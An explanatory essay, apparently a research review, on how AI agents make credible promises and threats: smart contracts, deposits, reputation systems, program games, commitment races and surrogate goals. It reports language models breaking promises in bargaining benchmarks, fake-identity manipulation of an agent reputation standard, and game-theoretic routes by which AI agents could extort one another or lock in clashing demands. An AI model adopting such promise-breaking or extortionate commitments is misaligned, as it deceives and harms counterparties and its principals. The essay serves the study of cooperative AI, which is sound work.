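In the Prisoner's Dilemma with turns, a sincere promiser gets 1 if nobody believes it and 3 if everybody does, so it would give up as much as 2 to become fully legible. Threatener would give up as much as 4 to be able to show that it was bound, or 3.5 if the inspection missed 10% of bound threateners. A Target that will never give in also benefits from being legible, because Threatener then has no reason to bind itself. But a Target that would give in gains by staying opaque, and so does a bluffer. Others may draw conclusions from an agent's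 reluctance to become legible, unless so many agents are opaque for ordinary reasons that opacity reveals little.

Leskelä suggests that early systems may not stay bad at making credible commitments, because the benefits of doing so could lead them to redesign themselves to be more transparent. Competition could delay this, because an agent that gave up capability to become more transparent might fall behind before it found anyone to make a deal with.

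AI systems may become somewhat more legible for commercial reasons. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verification, proving which version of a model is running appears technically feasible and commercially useful. Customers could confirm that they were using the model that outside evaluators had tested, and developers could detect tampering by insiders. Agents built on such systems could then prove, at little extra expense, which weights they run, though working out what those weights will do would remain much harder.

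That remaining work may favour promises over threats, because the inspector must also put in effort. A partner who hopes to gain from a promise has a reason to study the promiser's network, while Target has no wish to help Threatener become more credible. Target could decline to look, much as the family in Schelling's kidnapping example benefits when the kidnapper can't reach it, but this protects Target only if Threatener expects it not to look. Threatener could also pay a well-known auditor to examine its network and publish the result, which would make it hard for Target to stay ignorant.

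## Contracts enforced from outside the agents

Agents that can't read each other's code or weights can still commit if something outside them penalizes them for breaking their word. People mostly use courts for this, but courts enforce only some contracts. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if no ransom is paid. Some of the substitutes for courts available to AI agents would enforce threats as readily as promises.

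### Deposits and smart contracts

A deposit is a forfeit that an agent hands over in advance. Threatener could leave 2 units with an outsider, who would destroy them if Threatener backed down after a refusal. A promiser could make a deposit too.

On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, a program called a smart contract can take the outsider's place. It holds money and pays it out by rules that anyone can read. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a cut in the game, in which the player who deploys it deletes some of its own later moves and the other players see which moves remain. Nobody has to approve the contract first, so no judge can reject a threat. Threatener can get the deposit released only if the code allows it.

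But a smart contract has no direct access to events outside the blockchain, so somebody has to report whether the harm took place. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for hiring AI agents, gives this job to an evaluator, who decides whether the client's money goes to the provider or back to the client. It is harder to keep an evaluator honest about threats than about promises. When a promiser cheats, its partner wants the truth to come out, but after Target refuses a threat, both sides gain from a false report that the harm has happened. The report would save Threatener a loss of 1 and Target a loss of 8, so together they could offer the evaluator almost 9 to lie.

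*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) gives a formula for how large a deposit is needed to deter a service provider from stealing its clients' money. In one example, a provider handles 100 units, could steal 60 of them, and earns a fee of 10 if honest. Starting again under a new name would cost it 10, and it loses 0.05 for each unit it has on deposit. Theft becomes less profitable than honesty once the deposit passes about 42 units, where theft leaves 60 − 42 − 10 = 8 and honesty leaves 10 − 2 = 8. If a new name is free, the deposit must exceed about 53. The calculation covers only a single period. Including future business would lower the deposit needed, and including the cost of doing good work would raise it.

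An agent's deposit stays at risk even if the agent is renamed or replaced by another model. Copying is more of a problem, because a copy with no deposit can break the promise unless the terms cover copies. A deposit also can't deter an agent that would gain more than the deposit by breaking its promise. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that penalties fail when a rare opportunity is worth far more than the penalty, and cites a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind.

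### Language models that write their own contracts

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could draw up contracts and gain from them. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, has 80 boards, each a 4 × 4 grid in which nearly every square is red or blue. Two players try to cross the board from one corner to the opposite one, and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One holds red chips and the other blue, so a player needs the other's help on many routes. A player who arrives gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. On 20 boards both players can finish without help, on 20 neither can, and on 40 only one can.

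In the main version, players promise to supply chips for some of each other's later steps and can break these promises when the step comes. Six models each played against a copy of themselves and were told to care only about their own score. On average, they broke 32% of their promises, including those they no longer had the chips to keep. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

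Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. One type of code contract lists who pays for which squares, and the game makes the payments automatically. A player who can't pay scores zero. Another type transfers points when a player finishes. In the natural-language version, the negotiation itself is the contract, and a separate model reads it at every move to judge whether it covers that move.

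| | No contract | Code, paying for squares | Code, sharing points | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward when players promise later payments (maximum 1) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Joint reward when players swap chips at once | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Contracts that covered squares raised the joint reward by 0.12 when payment came later, but by only 0.03 when players swapped chips immediately. This is consistent with contracts helping mainly by removing the risk of a broken promise.

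On the boards where only one player needed help, these contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. This is odd for models told to be selfish. Wyse and colleagues suggest that getting a favourable deal requires planning the contract and a new route together, and that the models defaulted to even terms instead. Points are easier to bargain over, and enforcement can also hold players to very lopsided deals. In 39% of the points contracts on these boards, only one player stood to receive any points. In one negotiation, the stronger player first demanded 20 points and settled for 18, giving only its help in return.

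The natural-language contracts did worst where neither player could finish alone. Both players finished in 79% of games with code contracts for squares, 61% with no contract and 46% with natural-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed 2 chips from the other, so they still had to make deals during the game. Players proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4 with code contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language ones. Models that declined to trade cited the existing contract 94% of the time under natural language and 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement. They found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves that the judge had approved, but they didn't check for moves the judge may have wrongly rejected.

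The main results come from models well behind today's, each playing against itself, and five of the six played each board only once. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the ranking of contract types in its results held. A smaller test that paired different models is perhaps more telling. When GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other, Qwen-3-30B broke all 31 promises that came due, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points. With a code contract for squares, GPT-4.1 averaged 54. But the game's software enforced these contracts perfectly and for free, which no real enforcer will do.

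### An arbitrator that only verifies

Leskelä proposes an arbitrator that would check commitments but punish nobody. Agents with unusual aims might accept such an arbitrator more readily than a ruler, since they need only expect to gain from being able to make voluntary commitments. Leskelä hopes the participants would also stop the arbitrator from being used for extortion, which would harm them on average.

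The agents could build the arbitrator together, but AI developers could also set it up, or a single agent that others find unusually credible might offer to arbitrate in return for security and resources. Relying on a single agent would require the least coordination, but everyone would then depend on one party with its own goals. The arbitrator might be needed only temporarily if agents settle most of their valuable agreements early.

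A verdict applies to the system that the arbitrator examined, so a replacement needs a new examination. The verdict still applies if the system is renamed, provided others can match its weights to the report. An exact copy has the same dispositions, though it may soon face different circumstances.

### Vouching for strangers

An agent B that vouches for agents A and C to each other could charge for the service. The Myerson value, a rule for sharing gains among parties who can deal only through certain links, shows what B's position might be worth. If A and C could gain a total of 12 by trading but can't trust each other without B, the rule gives each of the three agents 4, even though B adds nothing to the trade itself.

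If the agents in a chain of trust share components, one trick may fool them all. Anyone who can copy software can also create many agents that vouch for one another.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage cheats can do by treating trust as a quantity that can be used up. Each agent limits how much it trusts each neighbour with. A payment to a stranger goes through only if chains of neighbours have enough unused trust to cover it, and the payment ties up that trust. The trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied, but is permanently used up if the buyer complains. If honest agents extend 20 units of trust in total to a group of cheats, no more than 20 units of honest agents' payments to the group can be at risk at once, however many identities the cheats invent. The limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities.

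Cheats could also pose as buyers and use up honest agents' trust with false complaints. They would first have to pay honest sellers, and a cap on chain length limits the damage they can do per payment. The scheme still has to start from a few agents that everyone assumes are honest. An agent loses the trust it has built up if it takes a new name, but not if it swaps its model.

### Reputation without a fixed identity

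Gatta and colleagues point out that reputation gives an agent a reason to cheat as well as a reason to behave, because an agent with a good name handles larger sums and so has more to steal. If it can easily return under a new name, it may do best to build a reputation and then steal. Leskelä adds that when stakes rise over time, even an agent that means to cheat later will behave well while little is at stake. A clean record is least useful for predicting how an agent will behave in the deal that matters most, especially if winning that deal would remove its need for partners.

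The first large attempt at a reputation system for AI agents has been easy to manipulate. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard in use since January 2026, lets agents register identities and rate each other. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. Posting a rating typically cost less than six cents. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but the system barely restricts what numbers reviewers can submit, so one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to 0. The standard includes a warning against using raw averages, but it leaves others to supply the filters, and these mostly don't exist yet. Each identity is also a token that its owner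 can transfer, along with the reputation attached to it.

An agent can keep its name and owner while the model behind it changes. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same persona, memories and rules, then pressed them to break workplace regulations. Google's Gemma followed the regulations in 97.1% of runs and GLM in 93.8%, so an agent that switched from Gemma to GLM would break them about twice as often. Swapping GLM for DeepSeek made no detectable difference. Asked beforehand, all three models professed strong commitment in every run, so a partner could not learn by asking the new model whether it would break the rules more often.

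*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, model version, wallet and past behaviour. That would expose a replacement, but an agent can also be copied. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether two processes that receive the same memory are both the original. If both may use the same record of past behaviour, each can cheat a different partner before news of the cheating spreads.

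Language models also seem to make poor use of reputation when nobody is faking it. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. With no mechanism, they scored 7% on a scale from 0% for universal defection to 100% for full cooperation. Seeing a new partner's record raised this to 32%, or only 23% when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models scored 59% in repeated play with the same partner, 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator, and 80% with contracts that included payments between players. In a simulation where better-scoring models became more common, repetition, mediators and contracts all came close to 100%. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run that simulation for reputation.

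### Whoever executes the contract

A contract can run exactly as written and still let whoever runs it profit at an agent's expense. On a blockchain, the block producer is the computer whose turn it is to add the next batch of transactions. It chooses which transactions to include and in what order, and it can see pending transactions and simulate their results. If an agent's contract is about to buy 10 units at any price up to 105 each, and the market price is 100, the block producer can buy the units first and sell them to the agent at 105, for a profit of 50. This kind of profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

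Sun and colleagues see the same danger wherever agents rely on a mediator. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who sees bids of 100 and 60 can add a fake bid of 99, so that the winner pays 99 instead of 60. Agents that won't show each other their parameters may show them to a trusted go-between, who can then take bribes to misreport them. The go-between runs little risk because no single agent has the evidence to prove the misreporting. Cryptography can hide an agent's plans from the executor, but this protects a purchase better than a commitment, because a threat or promise works only if the other side sees it before it acts.

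In the threat game, a block producer could hold back Target's payment until after the deadline, so that Target suffered the harm despite giving in. It could also sell the right to commit first. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that going first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract, and that it can be very valuable. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a vendor that charges a buyer the full value of an item by committing first to a strategy that depends on what the others commit to. In the threat game, Threatener gets 4 instead of 0 if its contract takes effect first, while Target keeps 10 instead of 6 if its commitment to refuse does. Each would pay up to 4 to go first, so a block producer that auctioned the position could take nearly all of the winner's gain.

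## When both sides can bind themselves

Committing first is valuable because the other side then has to adapt. In a program game, neither player has to commit first, because each program can read the other's code and respond to it. This lets agents cooperate, but it also lets one agent extort payment from another.

Suppose Threatener and Target play the threat game by submitting programs that read each other. Threatener can do the harm even if Target pays, which would leave Threatener with 3 and Target with −2. Target can then guarantee itself only 2, by refusing, and Threatener can guarantee itself 0. The folk theorem for program games therefore allows both of these outcomes:

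- Target pays, and the payoffs are (4, 6). Threatener's program does the harm unless Target's program is the agreed one. Target's program pays if Threatener's program is the agreed one and refuses otherwise. With any other program, Target would get at most 2 instead of 6, and Threatener would get at most 0 instead of 4.
- Target pays nothing, and the payoffs are (0, 10). Target's program refuses whatever it reads, and Threatener's program never does the harm. Threatener would get at most 0 with any other program, and Target already has its best possible payoff.

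If Threatener could choose the size of its demand, any payment up to 8 could be an equilibrium, because Target would still keep at least 2. If Threatener couldn't harm Target after being paid, Target could guarantee itself 6 by paying, but both outcomes would still be equilibria.

Transparency makes the extortion credible. In the original game, backward induction ruled out payment because Threatener would back down after a refusal, but here Threatener can't change a program it has already submitted. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the general point that aggressive commitments might become more attractive when agents can verify each other's decision algorithms. Target can use the same transparency to show that it will never pay. The equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect of each other, and their expectations may not match. If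 Threatener submits the extorting program and Target submits the one that always refuses, the payoffs are (−1, 2).

### Incompatible demands

Agents can also clash when they are only trying to divide something. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has too, and the two demands can't both be met.

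Suppose A and B divide 100 units, and each must lock in a demand of 60 or 40 before seeing the other's. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the units evenly, and if both demand 60, they get nothing. In two of the equilibria, one agent demands 60 and the other 40, and each agent prefers the one in which it gets 60.

In another equilibrium, both agents randomise. Let *x* be the probability that B demands 60. Demanding 60 is worth 60(1 − *x*) to A, and demanding 40 is worth 40*x* + 50(1 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is 0.2. Each agent therefore demands 60 a fifth of the time, and they clash in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). A clash is much more likely when the possible demands are further apart.

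| Possible demands | Chance that each makes the high demand | Chance of a clash | Average share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 40 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 or 30 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 or 20 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 or 10 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

If an agent's only alternative to demanding 80 is asking for 20, it has little to lose in a clash, so only a high probability of a clash will deter it.

Agents that are not in equilibrium can clash more often than this. Demanding 80 is A's best choice whenever it thinks B is less than 60% likely to do the same. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to demand 80, both demand it and get nothing, although each chose correctly given its beliefs. Clifton argues that better credibility and disclosure can't remove this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit while unsure what others will commit to.

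People also fail to agree when they have nothing to hide about the stakes. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs of people bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $20 for one person and $5 for the other. They could divide the tickets equally, or give 80 to the person with the smaller prize so that both had the same expected winnings. They could exchange messages and offers until a deadline, yet 8% to 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when they weren't sure what the other knew.

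Roth explained these failures in 1985 with a model much like the one above, in which each person randomises between two demands. The model's predictions were close to the observed failure rates, but a later, more comprehensive experiment showed that it didn't fully explain how those rates varied.

### When a commitment might not hold

A bargainer may also be unsure whether its own commitment will hold. Crawford modelled this in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) examines a close variant. Each player announces a demand before learning what it would lose by backing down. In a dispute over an Indian anti-corruption bill, for example, neither the government nor the activist Anna Hazare could be sure how the public would react to their incompatible demands. Hazare's movement then attracted so much support that he had more to lose by backing down, and the government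 eventually gave in.

Suppose each player has a 30% chance of finding that it can't back down, and otherwise can do so freely. If neither is bound, they split the 100 units evenly. A player whose rival demands 50 could also demand 50 and be sure of getting it. If it demands everything instead, there are four possibilities:

- Both are bound (9%), and it gets nothing.
- Only it is bound (21%), and it gets 100.
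- Only its rival is bound (21%), and it gets 50.
- Neither is bound (49%), and it gets 50.

This averages 56, so demanding everything is better. The rival has the same incentive, and when both demand everything, they lose the 100 units 9% of the time and average 45.5 each. Dutta shows that whenever the chance of being bound is below a half, every equilibrium in this kind of model carries some risk of disagreement. When the chance is higher, an even split can be an equilibrium in this example, but so can both players demanding everything. If each player is 90% likely to be bound, both demanding everything leads to disagreement 81% of the time.

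In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, a commitment device works with a fixed probability, and uncertainty about whether it will work leads both sides to demand everything. Dutta traces this result to the assumption that the size of a demand doesn't affect whether the other side backs down. In one of Dutta's versions, the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. A larger demand then gives the other side less reason to back down, because doing so would leave it with less. If both sides face the same uncertain penalty, each wants its demand to be the smaller one, and disagreement disappears. It also disappears if the penalties are independent and tend to be high enough.

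A lock that either works or fails, whatever the AI system has demanded, is like Ellingsen and Miettinen's device. A system that would forfeit a deposit by backing down can still weigh that loss against what it would lose in a clash, as in Dutta's model. These models suggest that forfeitable deposits may be less dangerous than locks when both sides can commit.

Commitments that wear off lead to delay instead of permanent conflict. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the two sides first commit to incompatible offers, then wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as commitments become less and less likely to bind, outcomes approach the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise. Human resolve often fades, but a commitment written in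 code wears off only if somebody designs it to.

In an experiment, people used binding commitments far less aggressively than theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, asked pairs to divide 12 euros. One person made an offer, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit in advance to a minimum, theory predicted that they would insist on 10 euros, but they mostly asked for about half. When both could commit at the same time, both sides demanded close to half. In the later rounds of both versions, pairs lost almost no money to disagreement, whereas without commitments people continued to reject low offers. The findings fit best with explanations based on reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. AI systems trained on human behaviour might pick up a similar habit, but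 it would prevent clashes only where they agreed on what counted as half.

### Racing to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that AI systems may have a strong incentive to commit before they have thought carefully. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Because such an agent makes threats when it expects them to work, and gives in to credible threats when resisting would be worse, whoever commits first can control what the others do.

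Committing "first" here means committing before learning or predicting the other agent's commitment, which need not mean committing earlier in time. An agent that thinks for longer might predict a rival's demand and adapt to it, so it has a reason to commit before making the prediction. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

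Even defensive commitments can lead to disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose A and B divide 100 units, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B uses the Nash solution, A will demand 66.7, B will demand 50, and each will punish the other for bullying.

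Clever agents might foresee the danger and choose better commitments, but Kokotajlo argues that the incentive to commit early could lead them to do so before they were wise enough to foresee it. Serious threats and destructive fights are also fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, that others might find the commitment easier to believe, and that victims might be unable to retaliate. Reputation might also restrain an AGI less than it restrains people. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

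A deeper objection is that racing to commit helps only against agents that give in. Clifton mentions a solution by Yudkowsky for agents with different ideas of fairness. Suppose an agent thinks its rival's fair share is 50, but the rival insists on 60. The agent could accept with a probability just below 5/6, so the rival would get slightly less than 50 on average and gain nothing by asking for more. Conflict would then occur about one time in six, instead of every time, as it would if the agent always refused. This policy deters a rival that considers it before committing, but not one that has already locked in its demand, and a rival may avoid learning about the policy so that it can't be deterred.

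*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist such influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. An agent that doesn't simulate the other side is protected from manipulation, but it must choose its demand without knowing the other side's.

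### Closing the channel

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) breaks the race into smaller decisions. It divides an encounter between two agents at a time T, when both first know which single program each has committed to. After T, the programs bargain by reporting what they demand and what they will do if the demands clash. A program can make its demand and its response to a clash depend on what it knows about the other program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

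At any moment before T, an agent can make a commitment, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. Its commitments can be partial. For example, it might rule out accepting less than half, or hand later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, and leave the details until it knows more. This removes some of the pressure to settle everything early, but partial commitments can also conflict. If A and B are dividing 100, and A rules out accepting less than 50 while B rules out accepting less than 60, they can't reach a deal however much they think later.

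A channel might be a server that both sides trust to register their commitments. Suppose A wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove it has done so. If A keeps its channel open, B can register a demand for 60, wait for A to see it and get 60 when A settles for 40. If A closes the channel, B's demand can no longer influence A. B then does better by demanding 60 only if it thinks A is less than 20% likely to demand 60 too.

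Closing the channel therefore helps A only if B knows about it and thinks A might make a high demand. It is also risky, because B may close its own channel for the same reason. Schelling illustrated this problem using bargainers who commit by letter. Each is bound on signing, but the other doesn't find out until the letter arrives, so their letters can cross in the post and bind them to incompatible terms. A bargainer has an advantage if everyone knows it can't receive letters, since nobody can deter it from signing its own.

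### Why "I will yield if we clash" invites higher demands

An agent that can write conditional programs could make a high demand but lower it if the two sides' demands turned out to be incompatible. Such a program seems like an easy way to avoid conflict, but DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why an agent might not want it.

Suppose B's program demands 60 but falls back to 40 after a clash. If A can recognise this clause, A's best choice is always to demand 60, because B will yield. If B's program instead accepts whatever A leaves, A could demand 80 or 90. Without the clause, A would risk getting nothing by demanding 60. The clause prevents a clash by giving A the larger share. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the same point about an AI that promises to revoke its commitment if it discovers the other side has made an incompatible one.

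B must therefore choose between safety and a chance at a better deal. If the clause leads A to demand 60, B gets 40 for certain. If B commits to demanding 60 without the clause, it gets 60 when A demands 40 and nothing when A demands 60. Leaving the clause out is better on average if B thinks the probability that A will demand 40 is above 2/3. If the possible demands are 80 and 20, the probability that A will make the low demand only has to exceed 1/4. So agents have the least reason to include the clause when the demands are furthest apart, which is also when clashes are most likely. A more destructive conflict makes yielding more attractive. If B also lost 50 units it already owned in a clash, it would leave the clause out in the 60–40 game only if it was more than about 82% sure that A would make the low demand.

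Looking before committing creates the same difficulty. If B checks the server before choosing its program, A can infer that B probably means to adapt to what it finds. A's program can therefore demand more if B has looked. If A can't write such a program, it can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as B looks. B may then prefer to commit without looking, even though it could have seen A's program and avoided a clash.

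Agents might also coordinate because they reason alike. Under some decision theories, including updateless decision theory, an agent can treat its choice as settling what a sufficiently similar agent will choose. If A is sure that B's choice will match its own, A should demand 40, because both will then get 50. DiGiovanni objects that agents with the same decision theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

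A partial resemblance could be enough, however. Suppose A thinks B's choice will match its own with probability *s*, and that B will otherwise demand 40. Demanding 40 is then worth 50 to A, while demanding 60 is worth 60(1 − *s*). The low demand is better if *s* is above 1/6, or above 3/8 if the high demand is 80. Similarity can therefore prevent some clashes between agents that use these decision theories, but the similarity must be stronger when a high demand would gain more.

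DiGiovanni argues that agents with very powerful commitment abilities can't be sure of avoiding conflict, not that conflict is inevitable. A cautious agent could accept a smaller share. The next section covers ways to make conflict less destructive without rewarding higher demands.

### When better credibility increases losses

Clifton warned that partial progress on credibility could make matters worse, because agents might become confident enough to make threats that still often fail. In support, Clifton cites unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the threat game shows how this could happen.

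Suppose Target can verify a binding threat with probability *a*, and bluffs are so common that Target refuses any threat it can't verify. A binding threat is then worth making only when *a* is above 1/5, the threshold from the original game. The table shows the result for a Threatener that can bind itself.

| Chance that Target can verify the threat | Does Threatener bind itself? | Chance of harm | Threatener's average payoff | Target's average payoff |
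|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 25% | Yes | 75% | 0.25 | 3 |
| 50% | Yes | 50% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 90% | Yes | 10% | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 100% | Yes | 0% | 4 | 6 |

Raising the chance of verification from 15% to 25% lowers Target's payoff from 10 to 3 and gives Threatener only 0.25. Further improvements reduce the harm, but Target never gets back to 10, because a perfectly credible threat makes it give in every time. A small improvement can therefore help or hurt, depending on the starting point. The most dangerous level of verification is just above the point where threats become worthwhile.

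More reliable commitments can also help when several parties bargain. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models parties that declare in advance the least they will accept, where each declaration binds only with some probability. If everyone must agree, at least one equilibrium always wastes some of the possible gains. Equilibria without waste exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough parties. Under majority voting, every equilibrium avoids waste, presumably because the others can reach a deal without a party that demands too much. Groups of AI systems might therefore reduce conflict by choosing a voting rule that doesn't give each member a veto.

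### Threats compared with promises

The same improvement in credibility can affect threats and promises very differently. The table gives the two players' combined payoffs in the threat game and in the Prisoner's Dilemma where players move in turn.

| | Threat game | Prisoner's Dilemma in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody believes the commitment, and the speaker isn't bound | 10 | 2 |
| The commitment works | 10 | 6 |
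| The commitment fails | 1 | 5 |

A successful threat only moves 4 units from Target to Threatener, while a promise that is believed and kept creates 4 units. When a threat fails, Threatener does harm that benefits nobody, but in this game the first player's cooperation still produces something even if the second player breaks the promise and cheats. A small gain in credibility that persuades the first player to cooperate therefore raises the combined payoff at once, even if the second player often cheats. A broken promise can be far more destructive in other situations, such as when a country disarms because its neighbour promised peace and the neighbour then attacks.

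Leskelä expects credible promises to be easier to make than credible threats, because Target can refuse to examine a threat. If Threatener knows that Target examines fewer than one in five threats, binding itself is no longer worthwhile. Leskelä notes that Threatener could still bind itself if nobody was looking, but that this would be unwise.

Refusing to look works less well against very large threats. Even without looking, Target has some estimate of how likely the harm is, and the larger the harm, the less likely it has to seem for Target to give in. Threatener can therefore make up for poor verification by threatening something worse. A promiser can also make up for it by offering more, but then it has to deliver more when the promise works.

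Target may also need the information in order to trade, because it has to check the other side's promises, and the same program may contain both an offer and a threat. Target could ask a trusted third party to report only the offers. Otherwise, it would have to choose between missing good deals and learning about threats. Leskelä's argument is therefore strongest for agents that have little to gain from trading with the threatener and face only moderate threats.

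Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices. The best-known example is Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system. As Leskelä notes, the Soviet Union hardly mentioned such systems to outsiders, which limited their value as threats. But leaders who trust a secret device to retaliate after an attack still have less reason to launch missiles on an uncertain warning.

Leskelä thinks such devices suit threats better than complicated trade agreements, but some promises are simple too. A deposit that goes to the other party on a fixed date unless the promiser has paid is no harder to understand than a bomb on a timer. The devices therefore suit simple commitments of either kind, and they favor threats only to the extent that useful promises tend to be complicated.

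An automatic device can also carry out a threat by mistake after Target has complied. Suppose this happens in 5% of the cases where Target pays. Paying is then worth an average of 5.6 to Target instead of 6, still far better than the 2 it gets by refusing, so the threat continues to work. Threatener's average payoff falls only from 4 to 3.95, so it would give up at most 0.05 for a perfectly accurate trigger, even though the mistakes reduce the two sides' combined payoff by 0.45.

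## Redirecting threats so that less is lost

Even if agents choose their commitments carefully, some may still carry out threats or lock in demands that clash. A more modest aim than preventing this is to reduce how much is destroyed when it happens. The difficulty is doing so without changing who gives in. If Target stopped minding the harm, it would have no reason to give in, and Threatener would look for another threat that Target did mind.

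One proposal is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent or its principal values. Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about survival, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her values so that she also strongly wants to prevent any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead of killing her. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice survives.

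### The threat game with a harmless target

In the threat game, Target could appoint a delegate that counts a harmless act, such as Threatener burning its own money, as a loss of 8. Suppose burning the money lowers Threatener's payoff by 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would lose by doing real harm.

| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets | Value to Target's delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate gives in | 4 | 6 | 6 |
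| Delegate refuses, Threatener does the real harm | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Delegate refuses, Threatener burns the money | −0.9 | 10 | 2 |

Under either threat, the delegate compares a payoff of 6 for giving in with 2 if the threat is carried out, so it is equally likely to give in to both. Suppose it is unsure whether Threatener has bound itself, and gives in 70% of the time. Target averages 4.8 and Threatener 2.5 if Threatener is bound to do real harm after a refusal, compared with 7.2 and 2.53 if Threatener is bound to burn money.

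Target still loses 4 units whenever its delegate gives in, because a surrogate goal removes the harm from failed threats but does nothing to stop extortion. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal takes nothing from Threatener, so Threatener has no reason to resist it. Target also doesn't have to work out how likely a threat is or how much it would be worth sacrificing to avoid one.

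### Keeping the threat on the surrogate

When Threatener threatens only to burn money, refusing is worth 10 to Target and giving in is worth 6, so Target has a reason to cheat by using a delegate that always refuses. But Threatener would then go back to threatening real harm. If the delegate gives in to real threats 70% of the time, it must give in to these surrogate threats at least 69.4% of the time for Threatener to prefer them.

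The surrogate threat also has to be slightly easier to carry out than the threat against the real goal. If the two were equally good for Threatener, it might pick either. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that with this small advantage, Threatener never does better by threatening the real goal.

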